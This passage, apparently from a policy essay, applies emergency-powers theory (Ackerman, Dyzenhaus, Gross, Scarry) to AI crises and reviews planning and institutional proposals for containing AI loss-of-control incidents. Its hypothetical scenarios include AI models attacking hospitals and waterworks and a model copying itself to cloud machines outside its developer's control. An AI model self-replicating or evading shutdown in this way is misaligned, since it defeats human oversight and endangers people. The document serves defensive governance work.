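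The harder problem is making the limits last as long as the power. Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict the president's ability to seize property in a crisis. After 9/11, the Bush administration used it as authority to cut off al Qaeda's money. Officials could likewise cite the power granted by an AI emergency law and forget the conditions.

Limits hold better when they take effect without a vote. Under the 2008 act, Congress could stop the second $350 billion only by passing a resolution of disapproval, which the president could veto. The Senate blocked the resolution 52 to 42, and the money went out. The disputed parts of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them, which put the burden on the administration. Opponents of the provisions held out through two short extensions and won minor changes before Congress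 made 14 of the 16 permanent.

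## Ackerman's emergency constitution and its rising majorities

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes a rule called the *supermajoritarian escalator*, under which an emergency ends unless the legislature votes to continue it, by a larger majority each time. By contrast, a simple majority was enough to renew the Patriot Act's expiring powers. Ackerman was writing about terrorism, and he wanted governments to be able to reassure people after an attack without permanently taking away their liberties.

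### Neither war nor crime

Ackerman thought American law could treat a terrorist attack as either an act of war or a crime, and that neither category fit. A war on terrorism has no clear end, unlike a war between states, which ends with a surrender or a treaty. Officials can also suspect anybody of helping the enemy, so a president with war powers could lock up almost anyone indefinitely. Criminal law protects suspects better and has contained the Mafia, but it is based on the assumption that people trust the state to keep order, and a large attack weakens that trust.

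He therefore proposed a third category, a state of emergency in which the government acts visibly to prevent a second attack and then gives up its extra powers. Older emergency clauses, such as the one in the French constitution, deal with threats to the state's survival. Ackerman conceded, for much the same reason as Schmitt, that almost unlimited powers might be reasonable against such a threat. But terrorists who destroyed much of a city would still not govern it, so the state would survive. Ackerman worried more that it would keep too much power afterwards than that it would have too little at the time.

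Ackerman thus concedes the extreme case to Schmitt and applies his own account to the rest. No AI incident so far has come close to threatening a state's survival, so all of them fall within the scope of Ackerman's account.

### How the scheme works

The executive may declare an emergency only after an actual attack. It may then act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks if it is not. After that, the emergency lapses unless a simple majority continues it for two or three months. The next two-month extension requires 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. The powers end if nobody votes, whereas under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 they continue even when Congress neglects its duty to review them.

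Ackerman expected the thresholds to change behaviour long before they ended an emergency. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators with doubts can vote yes at first, when the measure would pass without them, and vote no later without looking weak. To show that there would be enough doubters, Ackerman counted the members of the House elected in 2000 who had sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on 80 per cent of fifteen votes. He found 115, and 88 could defeat a motion that needed 80 per cent support.

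The thresholds also give the executive a reason to hide its mistakes, since it can't rely on party loyalty to win over the opposition. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition a majority of seats on the oversight committees. The chair would also come from the opposition, and the governing party would choose from three nominees. The executive would have to give these committees immediate access to every document, and the committees would report to the other legislators before each vote, in secret session if necessary. When the emergency ended, an inquiry controlled by the opposition would have a year to publish its findings.

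In Ackerman's main example, emergency powers let the police detain suspects on weak evidence. Prosecutors would have to state their reasons to a judge soon after the arrest and produce solid evidence within 45 to 60 days. The government would compensate innocent detainees from the security services' budget, which would give those services a reason to release people quickly. Without such a rule, payment can come very late. In 1988 Congress awarded $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom the government had interned during the Second World War. Ackerman calculates that, allowing for interest, this was $3.36 for each day of a two-year internment.

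Ackerman treats the courts as a last resort. He would not normally have judges review the first declaration, because a country that has just been attacked cannot spare the time. Their main task is to step in if a president loses a vote and refuses to give up the powers. The public can easily follow a case in which the vote was 75 to 25 and the law required 80.

### A suspended AI service, vote by vote

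Ackerman did not discuss AI, but the escalator can apply to powers other than detention. *This Is Not a War* (Ackerman 2004), a reply to his critics, lists the temporary closure of businesses among the powers an emergency law might include.

Suppose Congress has passed such a law and it covers AI. Agents running on a popular AI service attack hospital networks, and many patients die. On day 0 the president orders a nationwide suspension of the service. Congress is in session, and the law sets the first extension at two months. In the table, a month is 30 days and every member votes.

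| Last day to vote | Majority needed | House (435 seats) | Senate (100 seats) | If the vote passes, the suspension can last until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | Simple majority | 218 | 51 | Day 67 |
| Day 67 | 60% | 261 | 60 | Day 127 |
| Day 127 | 70% | 305 | 70 | Day 187 |
| Day 187 | 80% | 348 | 80 | Day 247 |
| Day 247, then every 60 days | 80% | 348 | 80 | 60 days more each time |

If Congress is away on day 0, each date can be a week later. Both chambers have to agree to extend the suspension, so a minority in either one can end it. In the Senate, 41 members can do so on day 67, 31 on day 127, and 21, less than 4 per cent of Congress, on day 187.

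A president who lost the vote on day 187 might declare a new emergency the next morning. To guard against this, Ackerman would lower the threshold for a new emergency as slowly as it had risen. It would stay at 80 per cent for two months, drop to 70 and then 60, and return to a simple majority only after six months.

This safeguard may not suit AI. Ackerman designed the scheme for attacks that come years apart, and he admitted that no legal structure would protect liberty if they came too often. AI incidents already come more often than that. If a second, unrelated service caused harm a month after the first suspension ended, Congress would need 80 per cent of both chambers to continue a new suspension past its first week. It could probably get those votes after a disaster, but not after a moderate incident.

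### The first week

Under Ackerman's timetable, a crisis as short as the Hugging Face intrusion would be over before the first vote. The escalator governs how long a measure lasts and has almost no bearing on the first hours, when someone has to decide which systems to disconnect and who will do it. Instructions for those decisions have to come from elsewhere, such as a company's own procedures or a statute like the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

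Tribe and Gudridge's *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004) had raised the same difficulty about terrorism. They argued that the government can already ground flights and barricade streets in the hours after an attack, and that Congress could not meet to grant more powers until the immediate danger had passed. They saw no evidence that the following months were more dangerous than any others. Ackerman replied that a competent group will have prepared several attacks before it carries out the first, and that the security services, caught by surprise, need weeks to work out which of their many suspects are involved.

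For AI, the equivalent of a second attack is a copy of the model that is still running. OpenAI needed ten days to shut down the last version of its research model. If an emergency had begun with the first shutdown order, Congress would have had to vote while that version was still running. The escalator would have been somewhat useful even in July, and it would be more useful in a crisis where officials had to decide when a suspended service was safe to restart.

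A shorter order would never face a vote, so the requirement to win over 60 or 80 senators would not restrain a president who needs only six days. Yet six days without a service may do great harm to people who depend on it. A president could even issue several week-long orders in a row if there were enough incidents to justify them. Compensation, the courts and the inquiry afterwards would still be restraints, because they apply however long the emergency lasts. In a machine-speed crisis, these less famous parts of Ackerman's scheme matter more than the rising majorities.

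### When the burden falls on companies and users

Ackerman set the thresholds high to protect people whom the majority fears. He expected each wave of terrorism to produce its own "demonology", which would single out part of the population for harsh treatment. Few legislators will side with detained suspects, and a rule that lets a fifth of the legislature end their detention partly makes up for that.

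The customers of a suspended AI service are in a much stronger position than detainees, because they live in every district and can complain. Ackerman argued that angry constituents would make legislators think hard before each renewal, and this would be truer of a suspended AI service than of a detention programme. The company can also hire lobbyists, and by day 187 they would need to persuade only 21 senators to block renewal. If the service is dangerous but popular, legislators may be more likely to end the suspension too soon than to keep it too long, which is the likely mistake with detention.

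Ackerman's own distinctions support this conclusion. He separates relief after a disaster, when officials may seize property or impose a quarantine, from preventing further attacks by detaining suspects. The public sympathizes with people in quarantine and is unlikely to treat them as enemies, so he thought the law could concentrate on a fast response and settle their claims later. Suspending an AI service is more like imposing a quarantine than detaining suspects. The exception would be a service from a Chinese company with few American users, where the steep thresholds would be useful because fear of the company might be widespread and hardly anyone would defend it.

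His legal defence of the escalator is also hard to apply to an AI crisis. In the 1990s he had campaigned against a House rule that required 60 per cent for tax increases, and he remained wary of any majority that binds its successors. He treated the escalator as a special case because it would limit the suspension of *habeas corpus*, a prisoner's right to have a court examine the detention. The US constitution allows suspension only in cases of rebellion or invasion, but Congress routinely regulates business. A majority that lost the vote on day 187 could therefore try to close the service by ordinary law. This might be the best outcome, since a measure that is still necessary after six months should have to survive as ordinary legislation.

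Compensation would need changes too. If ten million customers pay $20 a month, refunding them for two months costs $400 million, not counting the losses of businesses that could not work. An agency that had to pay this from its own budget might leave a dangerous service running, although Ackerman expected Congress to cover part of such bills. Compensating a company whose carelessness caused the emergency would also be perverse. Ackerman proposed paying all detainees promptly and recovering the money from anyone later convicted of terrorist offences. Under an AI law, the government could likewise pay customers at once and recover the cost from a negligent company.

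The oversight committees would face a different difficulty, because Ackerman assumed that the executive held the secrets, but in July the facts were in the logs of two companies. A committee would have learned very little from government documents, so it would also need the right to see the records of the company that runs the service.

On balance, the automatic lapse is the part of the escalator most worth copying for AI, and the rise to 80 per cent is the part least worth copying. Ackerman was flexible about the numbers and thought almost any escalator better than none. An AI law could cap the required majority at 60 per cent, which would still require some opposition support in most Congresses.

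### Whether frightened politicians would accept the cure

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argued that Ackerman's account of politics undermines his remedy. A proposal defeats itself, according to Vermeule, when its author attributes motives to politicians that would keep them from carrying it out. Ackerman describes politicians who exploit fear to gain lasting powers. Such politicians seem unlikely to pass a law that takes those powers away after a few months, or to leave it unchanged once it begins to constrain them.

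Ackerman had anticipated part of this objection two years earlier. He thought politicians could act more responsibly in calm periods, and he hoped the Supreme Court would stop the president from detaining citizens on his own authority. The president would then need Congress's approval, and Congress could insist on the escalator in return. Ackerman admitted this might be "an academic fantasy". In June 2004 the Court ruled that the government must give a citizen held as an enemy combatant a chance to contest his detention. But Congress has still not adopted an escalator, so on this point the American record favours Vermeule.

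South Africa shows that the objection does not hold everywhere. Apartheid governments had ruled for years by emergency decree, and the constitution that followed included a short escalator. A simple majority can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it once for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60 per cent. Ackerman called this a breakthrough but thought 60 per cent too low, because the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats and could have renewed an emergency alone.

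South Africa's government could also get around the rule. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, it used an ordinary disaster law, which a minister could extend month by month without a vote in parliament, and kept it in force for about two years. Ackerman warned in 2004 that an emergency law is pointless if the executive has broader powers under other laws, and said that Congress would have to repeal those powers. A new AI emergency law would therefore have to stop presidents from using the old statutes on communications and economic emergencies to suspend a service for longer than the new law allows.

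An escalator in an ordinary statute is also weak because a simple majority can repeal it, as Minow (2006) points out in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*. Ackerman accepted this but replied that an attempt to abolish the rule in the middle of a crisis would alarm the public, and that some legislators who would vote for another two months of emergency would hesitate to destroy the safeguard itself. The reply is plausible, but it depends on the public knowing and valuing the rule, which they would not yet do with a new AI law in its first crisis.

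Minow also doubts that fear fades with time, since Congress renewed the Patriot Act in 2006 and enlarged some of its powers. But the vote supports Ackerman more than she suggests. The House approved the main renewal bill by 251 votes to 174, or 59 per cent, which would have fallen just short of his first raised threshold. Her doubts about the oversight committees are harder to answer, because a committee cannot request documents about a programme it does not know exists. Journalists and leaks, not Congress, revealed the Bush administration's secret prisons and domestic surveillance, and the opposition party was timid even after it knew about them.

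### Vague powers and the ordinary constitution

Tribe and Gudridge complained that Ackerman set out the timetable carefully but left the powers vague. They saw a dilemma. If Congress lists the powers beforehand, it may grant unnecessary powers and omit necessary ones, since hackers who cut off electricity to the north-eastern states for a month in winter would require different measures from a suicide bomber on the run. If Congress waits for the crisis, it will have to weigh liberty against security in the first days of panic, when it is least able to do so well.

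Ackerman answered that he would allow curfews, evacuations and restricted access to reservoirs, and would forbid the government to spread false information. He left new forms of surveillance as a hard case. He also said that the escalator was meant only to make whatever Congress chose temporary, not to settle such questions. This concedes much of the complaint, because an escalator limits the harm a badly chosen power can do without helping anyone choose a good one.

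They also feared that repeated votes might push legislators towards extremes, as research by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found in groups of like-minded people. Ackerman replied that the research dealt with jurors, who are novices, and that by the same logic a two-thirds rule would make it easier to override a president's veto. His argument is the stronger one here. But their warning that attackers could use a published timetable of votes to work out how long to wait applies with some force to AI. A hostile operator could leave copies of a model idle at little cost until a suspension lapsed.

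Tribe and Gudridge's deepest objection was that Ackerman would set the ordinary constitution aside during an emergency. American judges have developed a body of reasoning about rights over two centuries, and Tribe and Gudridge thought judges would need it most in a crisis. For example, Ackerman bans torture absolutely, but a judge deciding whether prolonged sleep deprivation is torture needs more than the ban itself. They also doubted that anyone could confine an emergency to its legal limits. After 2001, people invoked terrorism in ordinary criminal trials and even in a dispute over who could enter a law library in Chicago.

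Ackerman replied that this spread had happened without an emergency constitution, so it was not evidence against one. In his view, judges lower their standards after an attack whatever the law says. If they do so while claiming to apply the ordinary constitution, their rulings become precedents for normal times. He thought openly separate emergency rules would make that less likely. Neither side can point to a country that has tried the full scheme.

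The dispute matters less for AI than for detention. Ackerman's proposal had to suspend a basic right because it would let the police hold people without the usual evidence. An order to suspend an AI service restricts property and trade, and perhaps speech, but it does not require imprisoning anyone. The constitution's rules on compensation, fair procedure and free expression could stay in force throughout, and a judge could apply them to the order as soon as somebody challenged it.

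## Keeping to ordinary law, or breaking it and answering afterwards

Tribe and Gudridge wanted the ordinary constitution to apply in an emergency, which leaves open what an official should do when ordinary law gives nobody the power to act. Two legal scholars who distrust special emergency regimes give opposite answers. David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), argues that law can govern throughout an emergency if legislators, officials and judges all do their part. Oren Gross, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), expects that officials will sometimes break the law, whatever the law says, and wants them to admit it and let the public judge them.

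### What a legal warrant leaves out

Dyzenhaus distinguishes *rule by law* from the *rule of law*. A government rules by law if a statute permits what it does. Under the rule of law, it must also respect principles such as equality before the law and a fair hearing, and give reasons that a court can test.

South Africa under apartheid had plenty of rule by law. A 1963 statute let the police hold people for interrogation for up to 90 days. They used it to detain Albie Sachs, who later became a judge of the country's Constitutional Court. Two judges ruled that he could have books, because taking them away would punish a man no court had convicted. The government appealed and won. The highest court of the time reasoned that parliament had meant detention to put psychological pressure on people until they talked. According to Dyzenhaus, the ruling led the security forces to think they could torture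 detainees with impunity, while the government went on claiming it respected the law.

For this reason he thinks a merely formal warrant can do more harm than none. When a government openly acts outside the law, it suffers politically. If it offers a token hearing instead, it has nearly as much freedom and can also claim to be acting legally. A little legality, he writes, can be "more lethal to the rule of law than none". This is a good warning to judges but too strong as a general rule. Prisoners sometimes win even weak hearings, and courts can improve a weak procedure later, as the US Supreme Court did in 2008 when it ruled that the existing review of Guantánamo detentions was inadequate.

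Dyzenhaus proposes a remedy that legislators, officials and judges carry out together. Legislators pass a statute that says who may act and keeps the courts open. Officials give reasons for what they do. Judges assume that the legislature meant to respect basic principles and read the statute accordingly. If the statute's wording makes that impossible, the judges say publicly that they can no longer do their job. Dyzenhaus objects to Ackerman's scheme because it relies on judges to enforce the votes but not to protect the detainees.

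New institutions can help where ordinary courts would struggle. In 1997 Britain set up the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, where security-cleared lawyers could see the secret evidence against a foreigner facing deportation and argue on that person's behalf. A similar tribunal for AI could include engineers and read a company's logs in private. But good design does not guarantee effective review. When the commission rejected the home secretary's case against Shafiq ur Rehman, a Pakistani cleric, the House of Lords sided with the home secretary. Dyzenhaus reads the Lords' ruling as requiring almost complete deference to the government on national security.

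### Breaking the law in the open

Gross doubts that constitutional arguments restrain governments that believe they are in serious danger. He also thinks that emergency powers, once lawful, spread into ordinary life. Israeli officials, for example, often used emergency orders to send strikers back to work when nothing was urgent, because this was easier than negotiating. He would therefore keep the law strict and accept that someone may occasionally have to break it. His *extra-legal measures* model has four steps.

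1. The law stays as it is, with no exception for emergencies.
2. An official who believes that only an illegal act will avert a catastrophe commits it for the public good.
3. The official openly admits the act, its illegality and the reasons for it.
4. The public, directly or through its representatives, decides whether to ratify the act or punish the official.

A legislature may ratify the official's action by passing an act of indemnity, which protects the official from lawsuits or prosecution. Voters may ratify it by re-electing the official, a jury by refusing to convict, or a president by granting a pardon. None of these necessarily makes the action legal, and its victims may still get compensation. If the public refuses to ratify the action, the official may have to resign, pay damages or go to prison.

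The model separates two questions that people tend to merge: what to do now, and whether any available course is free of serious wrongdoing. Gross uses the example of police who torture a suspect to find a bomb in a shopping mall. He would keep the ban on torture absolute, even though he expects the police to break it. They might save thousands of lives and still deserve punishment. They can't know beforehand whether the public will forgive them, which gives them a reason to break the law only when the stakes are very high.

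John Locke gave the executive a similar power, which he called *prerogative*, to act for the public good without a legal rule, and sometimes against one. He thought it necessary because legislators cannot foresee everything and may be too slow. But he took the people's consent for granted, and if a ruler abused the power, their only remedy was to rebel. Gross wants the people to consent explicitly to a particular act after it has been done. He agrees with Schmitt that general rules cannot cover every extreme case, but his official, unlike Schmitt's sovereign, has to answer to the public.

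Gross and Dyzenhaus both admire Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in the 1944 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson wrote that a military order would probably end with the emergency, but that once a court had approved it, the principle behind it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later governments to use. Gross concludes that extreme measures should stay outside the law, so that they cannot become precedents. Dyzenhaus concludes that judges must refuse to approve such measures even when they lack the power to stop them. Still, both prefer an honest finding of illegality to a strained finding that the government acted lawfully.

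### Captain Little and President Lincoln

The best precedent for the model is the case of George Little, a navy captain. During hostilities with France, Congress let the president order the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them. Little followed the order and captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship that had left a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the seizure was illegal and that Little had to pay damages, although it was the president who had given the order. Congress reimbursed Little three years later, and neither the Court nor Congress changed the rule he had broken.

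When the Civil War began in April 1861, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army, blockaded southern ports and suspended habeas corpus without asking Congress. In a message to Congress on 4 July, he wrote that he had taken these steps, "whether strictly legal or not", in response to popular demand and public necessity, "trusting, then as now, that Congress would readily ratify them". Congress ratified his military measures in August, but did not pass a broader law protecting officials from lawsuits until 1863.

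Lincoln was inconsistent about whether necessity makes an illegal act legal or only excuses it. In 1864 he wrote that otherwise unconstitutional measures might become lawful if they were indispensable to saving the nation. He also acted alone for longer than the need for speed required. On 15 April 1861 he called Congress into session, but he set the date for 4 July, eleven weeks later. His example shows that a president can act first and then submit to the legislature's judgment, but it is little help in judging a crisis that lasts minutes.

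### Ten minutes and no statute

Suppose that at 02:00 the duty officer of a government cybersecurity agency learns that an AI model in a commercial data centre is breaking into the controls of a city's waterworks. Engineers think it will be able to change the chemicals in the water within ten minutes. No statute lets the agency shut down a private company's computers, but the officer telephones the cloud provider and orders it to cut power to the machines running the model, which also run a hospital's booking system.

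| | Dyzenhaus | Gross |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A statute says who may give such an order, on what evidence, and who will review it. | The ordinary law forbids the order. Nobody needs to have foreseen the case. |
| During | The officer finds a legal basis, does no more than it allows, and records the evidence and the reasons. | The officer decides that the danger justifies breaking the law and accepts the personal risk. |
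| After | A court tests the reasons and rules on legality and compensation. | The officer discloses the order and its illegality, and the public ratifies or punishes. |

The case is awkward for Dyzenhaus because the legislature has already failed to do its part, and he says he is not asking how officials should react when no legislation covers the emergency. But even without a statute, the officer has some law to use. The provider's contract probably allows it to suspend a customer whose machines are attacking someone else, so the officer could ask for a suspension instead of ordering one. Courts have also excused people who destroyed property to stop a disaster. In 1849 John Geary, the chief magistrate of San Francisco, blew up a house to halt a fire, and four years later California's Supreme Court held that he owed the owners nothing.

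A judge could apply the same principle to a data centre, but only if the officer could show that the danger was real. Ten minutes is long enough to record the telephone call and copy the alert to another machine. Both are worth doing before the shutdown, because cutting the power erases the machines' working memory.

Gross has an answer even if none of this law applies, but it is difficult to carry out. An officer with no legal authority will be tempted to pretend to have some. If the officer admits this, the provider may refuse, because its engineers would be running a legal risk of their own, as Captain Little did, and the officer cannot accept that risk for them. Germany has debated a similar problem. In 2006 its Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The next year the minister, Franz Josef Jung, said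 that he would give the order anyway, and the head of an association of fighter crews advised pilots to disobey it.

Hildebrandt (2010), in *The Indeterminacy of an Emergency*, also points out that officials who cannot tell how a court will judge them may be too afraid of punishment to act, even when they think action is necessary. Lincoln could gamble on the approval of a Congress that his own party controlled, but a duty officer worried about losing their income might spend the ten minutes looking for someone more senior.

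### Forgiveness after a successful rescue

Once a rescue has succeeded, few legislators will want to punish the rescuer. Dyzenhaus argues that officials would come to expect an act of indemnity, and would be right to expect it, so the risk that is supposed to restrain them would disappear. Gross concedes that when US officials have to pay damages for violating constitutional rights, the government covers the cost almost automatically. But he replies that forgiveness is never certain. One of his examples is General Andrew Jackson, who jailed a judge in New Orleans in 1815 and paid a $1,000 fine out of his own pocket. Congress took 29 years to repay him. By then, however, Jackson had served two terms as president, so his case probably did little to deter other ambitious generals.

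A successful rescue from an AI system may be harder to recognize. If the officer cuts the power in the ninth minute, nobody drinks poisoned water, and the hospital may suspect a false alarm. If the officer hesitates and people die, the public will probably forgive the next officer for acting on much weaker evidence. People tend to judge these decisions by how they turned out, when they should ask what the officer knew at 02:00. The public therefore needs the same record a court would need, even under a model that leaves the final decision to politics.

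Secrecy is a more serious objection, because the model relies on the official to confess, and the official has the most to lose by confessing. Gross acknowledges that an official might use the emergency to justify hiding the act as well as committing it. Thomas Jefferson believed that the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 went beyond the Constitution, but his admission was in a private letter. Gross also notes that presidents since Lincoln have almost always claimed that their emergency measures were legal.

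Secrecy weakens judicial review too. In 1941 Lord Atkin, dissenting alone in the House of Lords, argued that British courts should be able to test the home secretary's grounds for detaining a man without trial. The legal historian Brian Simpson thought this would have achieved little, because judges could not have checked the reasons the secret services supplied.

Shutting down a commercial AI service is harder to hide than a detention, since customers notice when it stops working. The reasons for the shutdown are easier to keep secret, because the evidence may reveal how the agency detects attacks and the provider has trade secrets to protect. The agency could still announce the order within a day and give the evidence to a closed tribunal.

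A later court ruling or public vote cannot undo all the harm, such as the deaths of patients if the power cut also stops their life support. Abiri and Guidi (2021), in *The Pandemic Constitution*, accept that judges should mostly defer to the executive at the start of a pandemic, but want stricter review as time passes. They would allow no such deference, even at first, when a government restricts political rights or changes the democratic process. Review that becomes stricter over time would suit an order that keeps an AI service closed for months, but it would not help with an order that does all its damage in an hour.

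When an order is this short, the choice of measure matters more than the date of the hearing. The provider can restore power, and the model will still be on its disks. If the officer had ordered the provider to erase the only copy, a court could compensate the owner but not recover the model. An official who acts without a statute should therefore choose the measure that is easiest to reverse, which might be cutting the machines' network connection and leaving the power on.

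Gross meant an illegal measure to be for "this time and this time only", and his model is much less convincing the second time. After one such night and the public debate that followed, legislators would know that the case can arise, how little time it allows and what harm a shutdown does. Gross would worry that a law passed in relief after a rescue might become a broad standing power, and a vague law probably would. But if legislators left the law unchanged, the next duty officer would have to risk prosecution for a decision the country had already approved. A narrow statute that required reasons and prompt review would be fairer to both the officer and the hospital.

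## Planning and rehearsing the response before the crisis

A statute could authorize the duty officer's telephone call at 02:00, but without preparation the provider's engineers might not believe the caller or know which machines to switch off. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people should deliberate before a crisis, and that training can turn their decisions into habits they can act on when it comes.

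### Deliberation carried by habit

Scarry was answering people who think that emergencies demand speed and flexibility, and therefore a leader who need not stop to debate. Her smallest example is a heart attack. A bystander who has learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation doesn't have to work out what to do or look for somebody in charge, because other people did the thinking years earlier, when they developed the technique and decided to teach it widely. According to *Three Models of Emergency Politics* (Honig, 2014), death rates fall where many people have learned it, and Scarry especially praises the Swedes.

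Her next example is Saskatchewan, in Canada, where communities sign contracts to help one another in floods, fires and droughts, and rehearse every year. The contracts specify who brings which tool, because otherwise everyone might bring a shovel and no one a rope. Her largest example is Switzerland, which supports nuclear bomb shelters for all its inhabitants, whereas the United States built shelters only for its leaders. Scarry noticed that American officials would carry special passes to get through traffic, but other drivers have never heard of the passes and have no reason to make way.

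An order to shut down an AI system could fail if the engineers who receive it cannot tell whether it is real. They may not know the official who gives it, and an AI system that can imitate a voice could give a false order. The engineers could check the order in a minute by calling back on a number that both sides had agreed on beforehand.

Scarry distinguishes the time it takes to decide from the time it takes to act, which those who argue for a single quick leader treat as the same. Honig adds the example of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, where first responders followed an existing plan for spreading the injured among the city's hospitals, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. But most of the people singled out for their preparedness had served in the military, so the habit of preparedness was less common among ordinary bystanders than Scarry would like.

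### What practice assumes

In all of Scarry's examples, planners know what type of event to expect, and many people can practise for it. Cardiac arrest is much the same everywhere, and Saskatchewan has flooded before. Honig contrasts Scarry's view with that of Douglas Crimp, an art scholar and AIDS activist. AIDS was unexpected and unprecedented, so there was no practised response to use, and the US government responded with indifference. Crimp and the protest group ACT UP pressed the government and the drug companies to act.

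Honig treats these as two models of democratic emergency politics, one deliberative and one activist. The AIDS case fits poorly with both Scarry's and Schmitt's accounts, because nobody had planned for the disease and no sovereign stepped in to decide the response. The people most affected organized much of it themselves, but they had years to do so, and a machine-speed crisis would not allow that much time.

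The two assumptions hold better for some AI tasks than for others. Huge numbers of system administrators could practise disconnecting a network and restoring it from backups, since the steps are much the same whoever the intruder is. Only the staff of the company running a frontier model can practise shutting it down, but they are also the people who would have to do it. A rehearsal might well have shown OpenAI before July how hard it would be to find every copy of its research model.

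Habit can also produce the wrong response. People who deal with many harmless alerts get practice at ignoring them, and on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue. Airlines face a similar problem and include rare failures in pilots' simulator sessions. Drills for AI incidents would likewise have to include serious alerts that look routine.

### Preparing capabilities

The second step in Schmitt's argument was that nobody can say in advance what it will take to end an emergency. Planners who work under *deep uncertainty*, where experts cannot agree even roughly on the odds, respond by asking what a government should be able to do across many possible emergencies, instead of planning for only one. Dutch flood planners and the US military already work this way.

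*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI. It starts with Britain's failure to predict how Covid-19 would spread. An influenza pandemic topped the country's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms. The ability to test millions of people quickly would have been useful against either disease.

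Their method has four steps.

1. The planners collect scenarios. They use four classes of crisis: loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each class they fix three either-or questions and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, they ask whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself.
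2. They list capabilities. Each one pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model.
3. They rate each capability against each scenario.
4. They choose a rule for setting priorities, such as preferring capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do serious damage.

Planners who state their questions first are less likely to let their preoccupations shape the results. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities derived from them.

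The table shows the five ratings in step 3. The last column gives plausible answers for a case in which a model has copied itself to rented cloud computers and the government wants to disconnect them.

| Rating | What the rater asks | Plausible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (yes or no) | Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes. The copy is running outside its developer's control. |
| Deployable (yes or no) | Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? | No. Officials would first have to find the machines and a legal power to disconnect them. |
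| Necessary (yes or no) | Would the response fail without it? | Yes, unless the cloud company acts on its own. |
| Effectiveness (three levels) | How far would it change the outcome? | A great deal if officials find every copy, and only partly if they miss one. |
| Side effects (three levels) | How much harm would it do to others? | Little, unless other customers share the machines. |

In the pilot, the research team itself rated only 13 of the 65 listed capabilities, each at most twice. Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 at once. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government missing any one of them is no better off than a government with none. That conclusion is too strong for such a small pilot. Twelve is the figure for the most demanding scenario, and the team counted a capability as necessary even if the response would fail without it only because another measure depended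 on it. A government that could contain most copies of a model but not all of them would still reduce the harm.

A more useful finding is that governments are less able to improvise a response to loss of control than to biological attacks or cyberattacks. The pilot put the gap between what a scenario called for and what a government could do without preparation at 62 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. These figures are again the team's own judgments. Their ordering is plausible, though, because governments already have laboratories and cybersecurity agencies but few ways of acting on a private company's model.

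The ranking of capabilities hardly changed under most of the rules for setting priorities. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top, so a government could start on them before settling its attitude to risk. But when the team counted only measures that could decide the outcome, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed models came first with 32 per cent. Good organization helps in almost any crisis, but in a machine-speed crisis the measure that stops the harm matters most, and governments cannot improvise it.

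This reply to Schmitt is about half successful. Emergencies may vary endlessly, but a government can do only a limited number of things to a computer system, and it can prepare to do most of them. The set of scenarios still limits what planners will think of, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would have chosen different ones. Their method also does not specify triggers, an omission they call "a deliberate non-goal, and a real limit". When they rate a measure, they look for the first moment when a well-meaning government would know that it should act and agree to do so. In a real crisis, officials may spend most of their time trying to reach that moment.

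### Who would act

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the American research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) give the first job to developers, who should write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and have fast ways of containing a model. They say governments should consider making companies report incidents, protect whistleblowers and keep track of large computing resources. But developers have not agreed on when to escalate a problem, and there are no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response.

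They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, therefore separates incidents where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. A response plan can't help once an incident of the second kind has begun, so governments have to invest beforehand in systems that are hard for an AI to attack. He finds that research has dealt almost entirely with preventing loss of control rather than managing it.

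*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes that AI safety or security institutes take charge in a crisis. Governments would give them formal duties and the money to carry them out. Several countries have such institutes, which test models under agreements with AI companies. The proposal makes sense because few other public bodies have comparable access to the models. But an institute that relies on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to act against it, so the power to give orders might be better placed with another body.

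Under the recommendations, each government would also have contingency powers that begin automatically when predefined conditions are met. Officials could demand data quickly and temporarily restrict an AI system's operation, within limits that courts enforce. The stated aim is to avoid a "regime of exception" outside democratic control. This is close to a full pre-authorized response, but the recommendations do not specify the triggering conditions.

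One recommendation for international action is to draft agreements now and keep them ready. American negotiators had a plan for phasing out HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, years before other countries agreed to it in 2016. A draft like this saves time in the months after a crisis, when governments are willing to negotiate, but it would help little in the first hour.

The easiest improvement may be to decide in advance who is in charge. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis, and they note that Britain has not yet said which body should work out what the government needs for an AI emergency. An official who already knows they are responsible can at least begin the response.

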